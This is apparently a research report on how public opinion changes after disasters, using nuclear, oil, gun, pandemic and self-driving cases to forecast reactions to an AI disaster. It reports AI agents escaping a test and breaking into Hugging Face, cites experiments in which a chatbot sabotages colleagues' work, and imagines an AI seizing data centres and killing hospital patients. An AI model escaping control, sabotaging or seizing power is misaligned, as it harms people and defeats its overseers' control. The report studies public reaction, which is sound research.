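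The evidence conflicts on whether mass shootings polarize opinion on gun control. Rogowski and Tucker found no sign that the Sandy Hook shooting did. In their panel, support for a handgun ban went from 34% to 29% among Democrats and from 7% to 10% among Republicans, so the gap, if anything, narrowed. But Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control* (2019) describes a study, co-written by the political scientist Schaffner, in which Democrats became more supportive of gun control after mass shootings and Republicans less so, and the two changes cancelled out. In both studies, national support stayed about the same.

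Trust is harder to assess because it can predict people's attitudes without predicting how those attitudes change. According to Kristiansen and colleagues, Visschers and Siegrist found that trust strongly affected how people in Switzerland saw the risks and benefits of nuclear power, both just before and just after Fukushima. If acceptance had fallen by 10 points among trusting and distrustful people alike, trust would have predicted acceptance equally well before and after. The Swiss finding is a reason to expect that people who distrust AI companies will be the most negative after a disaster, but not that their views will shift the most.

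### What people said they would do in a pandemic

Pollsters can also describe a disaster that hasn't happened and ask people how they would react. The Covid-19 pandemic was an unusually good test of this method. *Public Response to Community Mitigation Measures for Pandemic Influenza* (Blendon, Koonin and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of 1,697 American adults from the autumn of 2006. The survey described a severe outbreak of a new kind of flu and asked people whether they would follow various recommendations from health officials for one month. Only 41% said they knew what "pandemic flu" meant, so the subject was unfamiliar to most of them.

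Gallup asked Americans in 2020 about similar behaviour. The March figures come from Gallup's *Americans Step Social Distancing Even Further*, the April figures from *Social Distancing Efforts Have Cemented Into U.S. Life*, and the autumn figures from *Americans Less Amenable to Another COVID-19 Lockdown* (2020).

| 2006 question (and 2020 equivalent) | Would do it, 2006 (%) | Did it, 20–22 Mar 2020 (%) | Did it, 6–9 Apr 2020 (%) | Did it, 19 Oct–1 Nov 2020 (%) |
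|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid public events (large crowds) | 92 | 92 | – | – |
| Limit public transport (air travel or mass transit) | 89 | 87 | 89 | – |
| Avoid malls and department stores (public places) | 91 | 72 | 78 | 53 |
| Reduce contact outside the household (small gatherings) | 88 | 68 | 84 | 47 |

For the first few weeks, the 2006 survey was remarkably accurate, given that it had asked a hypothetical question more than 13 years earlier. Some of this accuracy was probably due to closures, because people couldn't visit shops that the government had shut. By the autumn, the figures for public places and small gatherings were about 40 points below what people had said in 2006. Blendon and colleagues had warned that people might follow the rules early in a pandemic and that the survey might be a poorer guide over several months.

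People relaxed even though they were still worried. In the autumn of 2020, 56% were worried that they or a family member would catch the virus, about as many as in April, and 61% thought the situation was getting worse. But 82% were confident that they could protect themselves in public, which Gallup suggests was partly because of masks. After an AI disaster, people might similarly stop avoiding AI products once they felt able to use them safely, even if they remained just as worried about the technology.

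Party divisions would have been much harder to foresee from the 2006 survey. Blendon and colleagues compared people by income, race and health, but their article doesn't compare Democrats with Republicans. In 2020, Gallup asked how likely people were to stay at home for a month if officials recommended it because of a serious local outbreak. Between spring and autumn, the share who said they were likely to do so fell from 91% to 87% among Democrats and from 74% to 40% among Republicans, which widened the gap from 17 points to 47.

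Reported behaviour also diverged quickly. Between late March and late April, the share of Republicans who said they avoided small gatherings fell from 76% to 60%, while the share of Democrats fell from 90% to 86%, according to Gallup figures in the Miami Herald. Gallup's *In U.S., a Small Retreat From Social Distancing* (2020) describes the resulting 26-point gap as the widest up to then. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* found that the parties already differed in hand-washing and social distancing on 20–23 March, about a week after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Those differences remained after adjusting for many demographic and geographic factors.

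Phone data confirm the division, but it was smaller in movement than in survey answers. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) used location data from more than 35 million smartphones. In February 2020, the share of phones leaving home changed similarly in Democratic and Republican counties. A gap appeared in early March and lasted until the data ended in February 2021. It was about 4.5 percentage points between two counties near opposite ends of the partisan range, whose Democratic vote shares differed by 50 points. That is about two-thirds of the overall fall in the share of phones leaving home, from 74.6% in early February to 67.8% in the summer. *County-level mobility and sociopolitical context in the spread of COVID-19* found a similar pattern, with the link to party appearing after the travel ban of 14 March.

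Even if we extend the phone result to compare a county where everyone voted Democratic with one where nobody did, the gap is about 9 points, far below the 47-point gap in what people said they would do. The two measures aren't equivalent, since someone can leave home once a day and still follow most of the rules. But Fan and colleagues warn that Democrats may overstate their precautions, and Republicans understate them, to show which side they are on. If AI becomes a partisan issue after a disaster, polls could exaggerate the division in the same way. Data on how many people actually stop using AI products would be a useful check.

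Fan and colleagues also ran a survey with 13,334 responses. Even among people in greater personal danger because they were over 65 or had a serious health condition, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to avoid seeing friends. The parties differed little among people who followed both liberal and conservative news outlets, but people choose their own news, so this group may have been less partisan to begin with.

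A hypothetical question also predicts people's reactions only if the real event resembles the one they imagined. In *Popular and Scientific Attitudes Regarding Pandemic Influenza* (Doshi, Blendon and colleagues, 2008), Peter Doshi objected that the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had been no deadlier than many ordinary flu seasons. In a survey, 94% of people had said they would isolate at home if they caught pandemic flu. Doshi doubted that all of them would do so in a pandemic as mild as those two.

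Australian surveys partly support him. *Responses to Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, Australia* compares answers about an imagined, potentially severe pandemic in 2007 with answers during the relatively mild swine flu pandemic in 2009. Willingness to stay at home for a week after exposure hardly changed (97.5% and 96.0%), but willingness to follow key social distancing measures fell significantly. Answers about "an AI disaster" may likewise concern a different event from the one that occurs, since one respondent may picture a failed power grid and another a robot uprising.

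### The cases side by side

The cases differ a good deal on how well a baseline would have served as a forecast.

| Case | Was the national level close to the baseline? | Did earlier views predict individuals' later views? | Did party or trust predict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, Netherlands | No, and least of all after 19 months | Better for opponents than supporters | – |
| Chernobyl, Washington State | Few significant changes in averages | Detectably on 10 of 18 ratings | – |
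| Deepwater Horizon | Not at first, but nearly so after four months | Yes, moderately | Party did, slightly |
| Fukushima | In Britain, but not in Switzerland or Japan | – | Trust predicted attitudes before and after |
| Sandy Hook | Yes | – | Party didn't, though studies of other shootings disagree |
| Covid-19 (stated intentions) | Yes for some weeks, then no | – | Party did, strongly |

A forecast of no lasting change in national opinion would have been right for drilling, guns and British views on nuclear power, but badly wrong in Japan and the Netherlands. There is less evidence on individuals. It suggests that people who were more negative before a disaster usually remain more negative afterwards, but with enough exceptions that forecasts for particular people would often be wrong. Party mattered most in the pandemic, when people were deciding every day whether to follow officials'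 advice and their political leaders disagreed about it.

These cases may make disasters look more influential than they usually are. Researchers tend to study events famous for having shaken the public and are less likely to study accidents that left opinion unchanged. Journals may also prefer papers that report a change. Rogowski and Tucker did publish a finding of no change after Sandy Hook, but that event was so shocking that the lack of a reaction was notable.

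Timing can add to the exaggeration. The second Swiss survey took place in the same month as the Fukushima accident, when coverage was at its heaviest. Studies that measure many attitudes are also likely to find some changes by chance. Even if nothing had changed in Washington State, 18 tests at the 5% level would produce about one "significant" result on average.

Some studies look for long-term change but have trouble tying it to the accident. Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014), in *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, interviewed people about 15 months before Fukushima and 20 months after it to learn why some former supporters had turned against nuclear power or become undecided. Between the interviews, the Swiss government decided to phase out nuclear power. People could have been responding to the accident, the decision or the long public debate about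 both. A short gap between interviews is the best protection against this problem. Rogowski and Tucker compared people who answered just before the shooting with people who answered just after it, in the same month, so there was little time for anything else to change opinions.

### Nuclear power, oil and guns compared with AI

Nuclear power is the closest comparison, because in both cases people fear rare catastrophes and depend on experts to judge the risk. But people have more direct experience with AI, since about half of Americans use chatbots. Someone who uses AI every day could weigh news of an accident against their own experience and see it as less typical of AI, or could find it more frightening if they relied on the system that failed.

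The nuclear panels also come from countries where the disaster didn't happen. After an AI disaster in the United States, Americans would be in a position more like that of the Japanese after Fukushima, whose opinions changed far more than Europeans' did. A disaster at home doesn't guarantee a large shift, since Deepwater Horizon and Sandy Hook had small or temporary effects on American opinion. Still, the reaction could be larger than the Swiss or British one.

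Oil is a poor match for AI because people can't easily do without oil. The more important petrol prices were to people, the less likely they were to oppose drilling, both before and after the spill. Few Americans would notice a similar loss if the government delayed the next generation of AI systems. But many businesses now depend on the systems they already have, and after a disaster their employees might defend AI as people in oil-producing counties defended drilling.

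Opinions on guns are more settled and partisan than opinions on AI. Before Sandy Hook, 34% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans in Rogowski and Tucker's panel supported a handgun ban, a correlation with party of about 0.34. In 2026, the correlations between party and worry about AI, and between party and wanting AI slowed or regulated, were between 0.05 and 0.24. Rogowski and Tucker think opinion on guns didn't change because political leaders were already so divided that people interpreted the shooting to suit their side. If they are right, opinion on AI should be easier to change, at least while the parties remain fairly close on it.

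Mass shootings were also familiar by 2012, with three or four a year over the previous decade. Most people had already formed a view of gun laws with such events in mind, so they learned little about guns from another, even an exceptionally terrible one. People would learn much more about AI from a first AI disaster, particularly if they had thought one impossible.

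## How opinion has responded to AI failures so far

AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or the Deepwater Horizon spill, so evidence on how people react to AI failures comes from milder cases. Researchers have described hypothetical failures to volunteers, and pollsters have occasionally asked the same question before and after a real failure.

### Fake campaign videos

In June 2024, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke tested how people react when they learn that politicians use AI to deceive voters (*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, 2025). They recruited 1,985 American adults through Prolific and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 500. One group read that candidates from all parties were using AI to make entirely fictional videos of their opponents behaving badly. Two groups read about more ordinary uses, such as drafting emails or tailoring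 messages to individual voters, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether work on powerful AI systems, and their use, should stop immediately and stay forbidden for the time being.

In the control group, 29% said yes, compared with 38% of those who read about the fake videos. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be from about 3 to 15 points. Support across all four groups was 32.5%, which implies about 31 or 32% among people who read about the ordinary uses. So most of the effect seems to come from the deception, not from being reminded that campaigns use AI.

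Reading about fake videos apparently moved about one person in eleven to support halting all powerful AI, including systems that have nothing to do with campaigns. That remedy goes far beyond the problem they had read about. Someone who objects to fake videos could ask for something narrower, such as labels on political adverts. The group also became keener on strict oversight of AI in elections.

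A second experiment later that month examined the role of party, with 4,451 participants split about equally between Republicans, Democrats and independents. Some read about deceptive videos from Democratic candidates, some read about deceptive videos from Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. In the last group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported halting AI. Jungherr and colleagues highlight that Democrats' support rose significantly whichever party the text blamed. If Republicans' support rose less, the 11-point gap would have narrowed. The 39% and 28% figures are probably out of date, because Democrats have since become the more worried party.

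People who read about their own party using AI to deceive were more likely to think it broke the norms of campaigning, but they rated the party as favourably as the control group did. They turned against the technology rather than the politicians who had misused it. After a disaster at a power company, the public might likewise demand limits on AI but be lenient towards the company that used it carelessly, although few people are as loyal to a power company as to a party.

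A real event could have a larger or smaller effect than the 9 points found in the experiment. Jungherr and colleagues note that a short text may understate the effect of repeated, emotional news coverage, and a quarter of the deception group couldn't correctly identify afterwards what their text had described. But participants answered right after reading a one-sided text, and the experiment doesn't show whether they still felt the same way a month later. Opposition to offshore drilling was nearly back to its old level four months after the oil spill, and the effect of three paragraphs about fake videos would probably fade faster.

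### From one system to all of them

Calling for a halt to all powerful AI because of a few videos makes more sense if people think AI systems are much alike. Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested this in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023) through 13 studies with 3,724 participants, using failures in government services such as benefits and law enforcement. People generalised more broadly from an algorithm's failure than from a human's. For example, people who hear that a program wrongly cut off someone's disability payments become readier to expect mistakes from other programs that do similar work. If a caseworker makes the mistake, they draw weaker conclusions about other caseworkers. This is probably because people see AI systems as an unfamiliar group whose members are much the same.

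Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied deliberate wrongdoing rather than mistakes. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a person or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant intentionally downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, which badly disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do good and bad things, such as saving someone in danger or breaking the law, and rated assistants of that kind in general. The sabotage lowered opinion of the whole group, and this effect did not differ significantly between human assistants and chatbots.

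In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants answered questions about AIs or humans in general. One bad AI still lowered their opinion of all AIs, but one bad human no longer lowered their opinion of all humans. Yet participants judged the named AI less harshly than the named human.

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it may be partly reasonable. An adult who has met thousands of people learns almost nothing about humanity from one more saboteur, but most adults know only a few AI systems and learn more from each new case. Many AI products also run on the same underlying model, so a fault in one may well exist in the others.

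If people react to a disaster this way, an AI company with a good safety record would lose trust because of a rival's accident. That would limit how far the public judges companies separately, as it seems to have done with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. However, both sets of studies used short, invented stories and measured people's opinions of AI systems, so they are better evidence of how widely blame would spread than of whether the public would want a ban.

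### A death in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. AAA, the American motoring organisation, had asked drivers a few months earlier whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, and asked again in April.

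| AAA survey | Afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle (%) |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78 |
| Late 2017 | 63 |
| April 2018 | 73 |
| January 2019 | 71 |

If AAA interviewed about 1,000 people each time, chance could account for a change of about 4 points between two surveys, so the 10-point rise in fear after the Uber crash was very probably real. The rise was larger among millennials, then in their twenties and thirties, whose fear rose from 49% to 64%. Ten months after the crash, overall fear had fallen by only 2 points. The question covered self-driving vehicles in general, so the crash seems to have made people more afraid of other companies' cars too, as we would expect from the experiments.

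The earlier figures make the effect of the crash less certain. Fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, and even after Herzberg's death it was lower than in early 2017. If the late 2017 reading was unusually low, some of the rise in April was a return to normal. Five days after the Uber crash, a Tesla driver died in California while using the car's driver-assistance system, so the April survey measured the response to both deaths.

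Later surveys don't show clearly how long the effect lasted, because AAA began to let people say they were unsure. On the newer question, 54% were afraid in 2021, 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. The new option could easily explain the drop from 71% to 54%. The 13-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is harder to explain, because it was larger than the rise after the Uber crash, yet no single accident of similar prominence came just before it. Someone forecasting only from the surveys just before and after the Uber crash would have underestimated how much the figure moves for other reasons.

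### The break-in and the warnings of 2026

Two events in 2026 gave pollsters a chance to see how Americans respond to alarming news about AI. The first was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. They had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face without either company knowing at first (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The story returned to the news on 26 August, when OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports about it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

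The second event was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He warned that the race to build AI could end in human extinction (TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026)). Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, echoed him and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Soon afterwards, major AI companies were calling for slower development.

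To use these events as a natural experiment, we need surveys that asked the same question before and after them. The survey dates matter because some results that appear to predate the break-in were collected after it.

| 2026 | Event or fieldwork |
|---|---|
| 19–23 March | Quinnipiac survey |
| 16 June – 19 July | Annenberg survey |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| August | Reuters/Ipsos survey |
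| 26 August | Technical reports on the break-in |
| 8 September | Coxon's resignation |
| 17–20 September | Reuters/Ipsos survey |
| 24–27 September | Quinnipiac survey |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC survey |

### What changed

In the Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society. That was the highest figure since polling on the question began in March, but only 3 points above August. Lange gives the September margin of error as 3 points. If August's was the same, the margin for the change is about 4 points, so chance alone could explain the rise. The August survey also came after Hugging Face's disclosure, so the comparison can show a response to Coxon and the companies' warnings but not to the first news of the break-in.

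Quinnipiac University's March survey is a cleaner baseline because it came before both events. Quinnipiac repeated its question about harm in September, and *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 1 October 2026) gives the repeated figure on data centres.

| Question | Before (%) | After (%) | Change | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos, Aug–Sept) | 36 | 39 | +3 | about 4 |
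| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac, Mar–Sept) | 55 | 53 | −2 | about 5 |
| Oppose an AI data centre in my community (Quinnipiac, Mar–Sept) | 65 | 72 | +7 | about 5 |

The share expecting more harm than good did not rise, and given the margin of error, a true rise of more than about 3 points is unlikely. The same share had risen by 11 points in the year before the break-in, so whatever caused that earlier rise affected this measure more than a summer of news about escaped AI agents did.

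Only opposition to data centres clearly grew, and the break-in probably had little to do with it. The 12-point rise Annenberg measured must have come almost entirely before the public knew about the break-in, because Annenberg's summer survey ended three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The smaller rise Quinnipiac measured could also have come before the disclosure. During those months, New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres and protesters in dozens of states campaigned against them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

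Other September polls can't show whether opinion changed, because none repeated a question asked shortly before the events. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI down would be a good thing, while 13% thought it would be bad. When asked to choose between the two, 73% chose safe, responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. These results are still useful as baselines for a later event.

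The same problem affects the CBS News poll of 18 September, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The break-in might have raised that fear, but a single reading can't show that it did. Labow gives no earlier figure for AP-NORC's question on pace either.

YouGov's repeated question about AI ending the human race is closer to Coxon's warning. Concern in September was much higher than in 2023 among liberals but about the same among conservatives. The polls were three years apart, so the rise can't be attributed to one month's news. But if September's warnings had greatly alarmed conservatives, their concern should have been well above its 2023 level, unless it had fallen in between. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have made conservatives less receptive to the warnings.

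### A warning heard at length

Warnings may still change minds, despite the weak response in the polls. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard University before and after an event on whether AI will cause human extinction (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Nate Soares, who leads an institute that campaigns on this danger, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

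Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from about 51% to 57%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The average rise was 12 points among people who said they had previously heard only a little about the subject, and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. People's first estimates did not significantly predict who would change their answer, which is slight evidence against biased assimilation.

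People in this audience were very unlike the public. They had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they began with far higher estimates than AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. They answered again straight after the talk, when some may have felt pressure to agree, and there was no comparison group. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, which might have changed how much people thought they had known. Still, if willing listeners moved by 6 points after an hour of argument, it's not surprising that headlines about a resignation had no large effect on everyone else.

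Inattention only partly explains the weak response. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even if only half of that 69% had followed it, the warnings reached about a third of adults. Reading that companies want a slowdown takes much less effort than spending an hour listening to the reasons for one.

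### Causes that can't be separated

Even the small changes in the table have too many possible causes. In the autumn of 2026, many midterm election candidates from both parties were campaigning against the expansion of AI. Voters blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, and many people feared for their jobs. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, whose main worry about AI was that self-driving trucks would replace him. If he had told a pollster in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, his answer might have had nothing to do with Hugging Face or Coxon.

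The warnings might have made Democrats more worried, while Trump's support for fast development might have made some Republicans less worried. Growing use of AI is not a very convincing explanation for any softening of opinion. People who use AI often are less negative about it, but expectations of harm rose between April 2025 and March 2026, even as the share who had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%.

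Unlike the Sandy Hook shooting, these events also had no clear starting point. News of the break-in came out in stages over six weeks, and the companies' calls for a slowdown came right after Coxon's resignation. Interviewing Annenberg's summer respondents again would help, because nearly all of them answered before the disclosure. Researchers could see who became more negative and whether those people lived near a proposed data centre, feared for their jobs or had followed the break-in. They still couldn't completely separate the effect of the break-in from the effects of other events in the same months.

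### Failures with few visible victims

Most Americans had no personal reason to care about the break-in. Nobody died, and most people have probably never used Hugging Face. The company reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to computer systems. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models its customers download. Coxon's warning was about a catastrophe that had not happened.

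The break-in also matched what people already expected. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% thought AI would harm personal privacy and data security, the most negative result for any of 13 areas of life. These people would learn little from news of a break-in. Even after the break-in, 52% told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

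The repeated questions also matched the events poorly. Someone could become convinced that AI agents might one day escape human control and still expect a chatbot to do them more good than harm in the near future. Their answer to Quinnipiac would be the same in September as in March. AAA's question was much closer to the accident it followed, because AAA asked people whether they would be afraid to ride in the kind of car that had just killed someone.

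The Uber crash had a named victim, and television stations showed police video of the moments before it. AAA's figure then rose by about 10 points, while neither general measure of opinion on AI clearly moved in 2026. Visible harm might explain the difference, but so might AAA's more specific question. A disaster with many victims would have the visible harm that the break-in lacked. The flat polls of 2026 are therefore weak evidence for either forecast, because they are about as likely if the public would react strongly to a disaster as if it would hardly react.

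## Which attitudes a disaster would probably harden

An AI disaster would probably harden distrust of AI companies and the demand for binding safety rules more than any other attitude. This is an inference, since no such disaster has happened and the events of 2026 were too mild to test it. It rests on five criteria:

- how many people already hold the attitude
- how firmly they hold it
- how directly the event bears on it
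- whether political leaders agree about it
- how much room it has to grow, either in the number of people who share it or in how strongly they feel

Support can fall much further where it starts high. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) compared support for nuclear power before and after the accident in 41 countries. Support fell by 4.5 points on average, but by 14 points in China and 12 in South Korea, where 84% and 87% had been in favour. Both countries are close to Japan, so fear of radiation may explain part of the difference.

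Firmness has the least evidence behind it, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center measured the stability of only four answers about AI. Most of this table's entries on firmness are therefore educated guesses.

| Attitude | How common | How firm | How directly a disaster bears on it | Do leaders agree? | Room to change | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of AI companies | Very | Fairly | Very | Partly | Mostly in strength | Hardens |
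| Demand for binding safety rules | Very | Fairly | Very | More than on slowing | Mostly in strength | Hardens |
| Support for slowing | Common | Moderately | Fairly | No | Up to 36 points | Rises, then fades |
| Support for a pause | Common | Weakly | Fairly | No | Mostly in strength | Mild support becomes strong for some |
| Support for a ban | Minority, if people have other options | Unclear | Fairly | No | A lot | Rises less than support for slowing |
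| Fear of losing control | Common | Weakly | Depends on the event | Partly | A lot, in strength | Mild fear becomes strong |
| Job worries | Very | Fairly | Hardly | Partly | Some | Changes little |
| Approval of medical uses | Common for research | Moderately | Hardly, unless the failure is medical | Mostly | Could fall | Mostly survives |
| Willingness to keep using AI | Very | Fairly | Depends on the product | Not much of an issue | Could fall | Dips, then recovers |
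| Wish to compete with China | Just under half | Unclear | Depends on who is to blame | Largely | Either way | Could rise or reverse |

### Distrust and the demand for rules

Many Americans already suspect AI companies of bad motives, so a disaster would seem to prove them right. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% thought they were seeking both power and these advances. These people have mixed feelings and could become much more hostile. That would show up more as a shift from "little" confidence to "none" than as a rise in the total who distrust the companies.

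The best argument against this forecast is that the companies called for a slowdown in 2026 and could say they had warned everyone. A company that had asked for stricter rules might gain credibility if a rival caused the disaster. If its own system was at fault, though, people would probably ask why it had kept building something it considered dangerous. BP won back some approval after its Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but Gallup found that Americans still overwhelmingly disapproved of how it had handled the spill.

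Demand for binding rules meets nearly all the criteria. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% minimal regulation to promote innovation. Party matters little, since 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest first in the May 2026 Fox News poll. People also don't want AI companies to police themselves. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should decide how advanced AI develops, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above technology companies.

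An experiment in seven countries suggests that a disaster in one field would increase the demand for rules in others. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, and the preference was similar in all three fields. It did not vary with left–right ideology, but it was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. A disaster would probably make more people see AI that way. However, like the study by Bullock and colleagues, this compares different people at one time, so it may exaggerate how much the same person's preference would change.

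A rally behind the government could weaken the demand for new rules. People sometimes trust their leaders more in a national crisis, and they might then feel that existing laws were enough. But trust in the government on AI is already low. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported that two-thirds of Americans held this doubt, and even Republicans were divided. The oil spill didn't produce much of a rally. YouGov (2011) found that a year later, about half of Americans rated the government's response only fair or poor.

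### Slowing and pausing AI

Support for slowing AI would probably rise while the disaster was in the news and then fall back. President Trump opposes a slowdown, so some of his supporters would immediately hear reasons to discount the disaster.

People might also conclude from a contained failure that AI is manageable. In the same YouGov survey, 64% saw the oil spill as an unusual accident and didn't expect to see many like it, and 57% wanted more offshore drilling. This argument is fairly strong if engineers stop a rogue AI system within hours, but weaker if the harm goes on for weeks. Gallup's *Americans Divided on Increased Coastal Oil Drilling* (2010) shows registered voters' support for more drilling falling from 70% just before the spill to 60% in early May and 52% in late May, as oil kept flowing and began to reach the shore.

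Support for a temporary pause is the clearest example of a mild preference that a disaster could harden. In Verasight's survey, 31% of adults favoured a pause only somewhat. After a disaster, many of them could come to favour it strongly, even if total support stayed the same.

A disaster could also drive away some supporters of an AI pause, because most of them have never had to defend it against their own party. A pause that Congress was debating would have a sponsor, opponents and economic costs. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, President Obama temporarily halted deepwater drilling. Gallup found that 66% of Republicans wanted to lift the moratorium, while 64% of Democrats did not.

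### Losing control and losing jobs

Fear of losing control of AI is widespread but probably not very deep. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was his job, also mentioned the *Terminator* films to the Associated Press and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. People like him already imagine machines turning on humans, but they got the idea from films. A real attempt by an AI system to seize control would give them a much better reason to be afraid, and might lead them to demand a specific policy.

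The weak response to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against this. But the break-in hurt nobody.

Job worries are very common, but they would probably change least, because people wouldn't learn much about their own employment from a failed power grid or a cyberattack. Jobs might even drop out of the news for a while. The main reason to doubt this is that anger about AI can spread from one subject to another. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, without a disaster. If people are angry at the same companies for several reasons, a disaster could make them angrier about layoffs too.

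### Medicine, everyday use and China

Approval of AI in medical research would probably survive most disasters. A cyberattack, for example, would give supporters little reason to change their minds about drug discovery. In Annenberg's winter survey, 57% expected benefits, ranging from 31% of people who didn't use AI to 72% of heavy users. Older people were more positive than younger people.

After a disaster, people may be less likely to keep supporting AI that treats patients than AI used in medical research. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* reports that Americans were less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses than with impersonal tasks such as proofreading. If a hospital system gave thousands of people the wrong treatment, approval of AI diagnosis could fall sharply. Support for AI in medical research would be most at risk if a terrorist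 used AI to design a virus, because people might then want to restrict the biological tools they now hope will cure diseases.

Willingness to use AI would probably dip and then recover. Worry alone doesn't keep people away, since Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI. But fear of a particular product can have large effects at first. In April 2011, a month after Fukushima, Ipsos surveyed 18,787 people in 24 countries about fish, rice, sushi restaurants and other products associated with Japan. Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy* (2011) reports that 80% were avoiding at least one of them, and that 56% of those, or about 45% of everyone surveyed, blamed the nuclear accident. Most of the people surveyed lived thousands of miles from the plant.

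A chatbot is harder to give up than seaweed for someone who relies on it for work, and many people use AI without choosing to. Even so, between Annenberg's winter and summer surveys in 2026, the share of Americans who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Summer holidays may explain some of that. A disaster could cause a larger drop, especially among people who use AI only occasionally.

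Support for competing with China could rise or fall. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. After a disaster at an American company, some people would blame the race, and others would worry that a pause would leave the country further behind.

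The effect on policy may be small in any case, because most voters choose caution over competition when pollsters ask them to pick between the two. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

### Three kinds of disaster

Suppose an AI system tries to take control of a network of data centres, kills people by cutting the power to hospitals, and fails only because staff shut it down by hand. This would most directly reinforce the fear of losing control of AI. It would also be a strong argument for a pause, since nobody could be sure of stopping the next model. Companies would emphasise that people had stopped this one. The public would be more likely to accept that defence if the shutdown had followed a tested plan than if it had depended on luck.

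After deliberate misuse, such as a criminal group using a chatbot to plan a deadly attack, many people would blame the group and ask why the company had let it have the tool. They could demand identity checks, limits on what models will answer and penalties for careless companies without wanting AI development to slow down. The Sandy Hook shooting is comparable because a person also caused that harm with a widely available tool, and views on gun laws hardly moved afterward. If the attackers worked for a foreign government, the public's wish to compete would probably grow, and people would be more likely to rally behind the president than after an accident.

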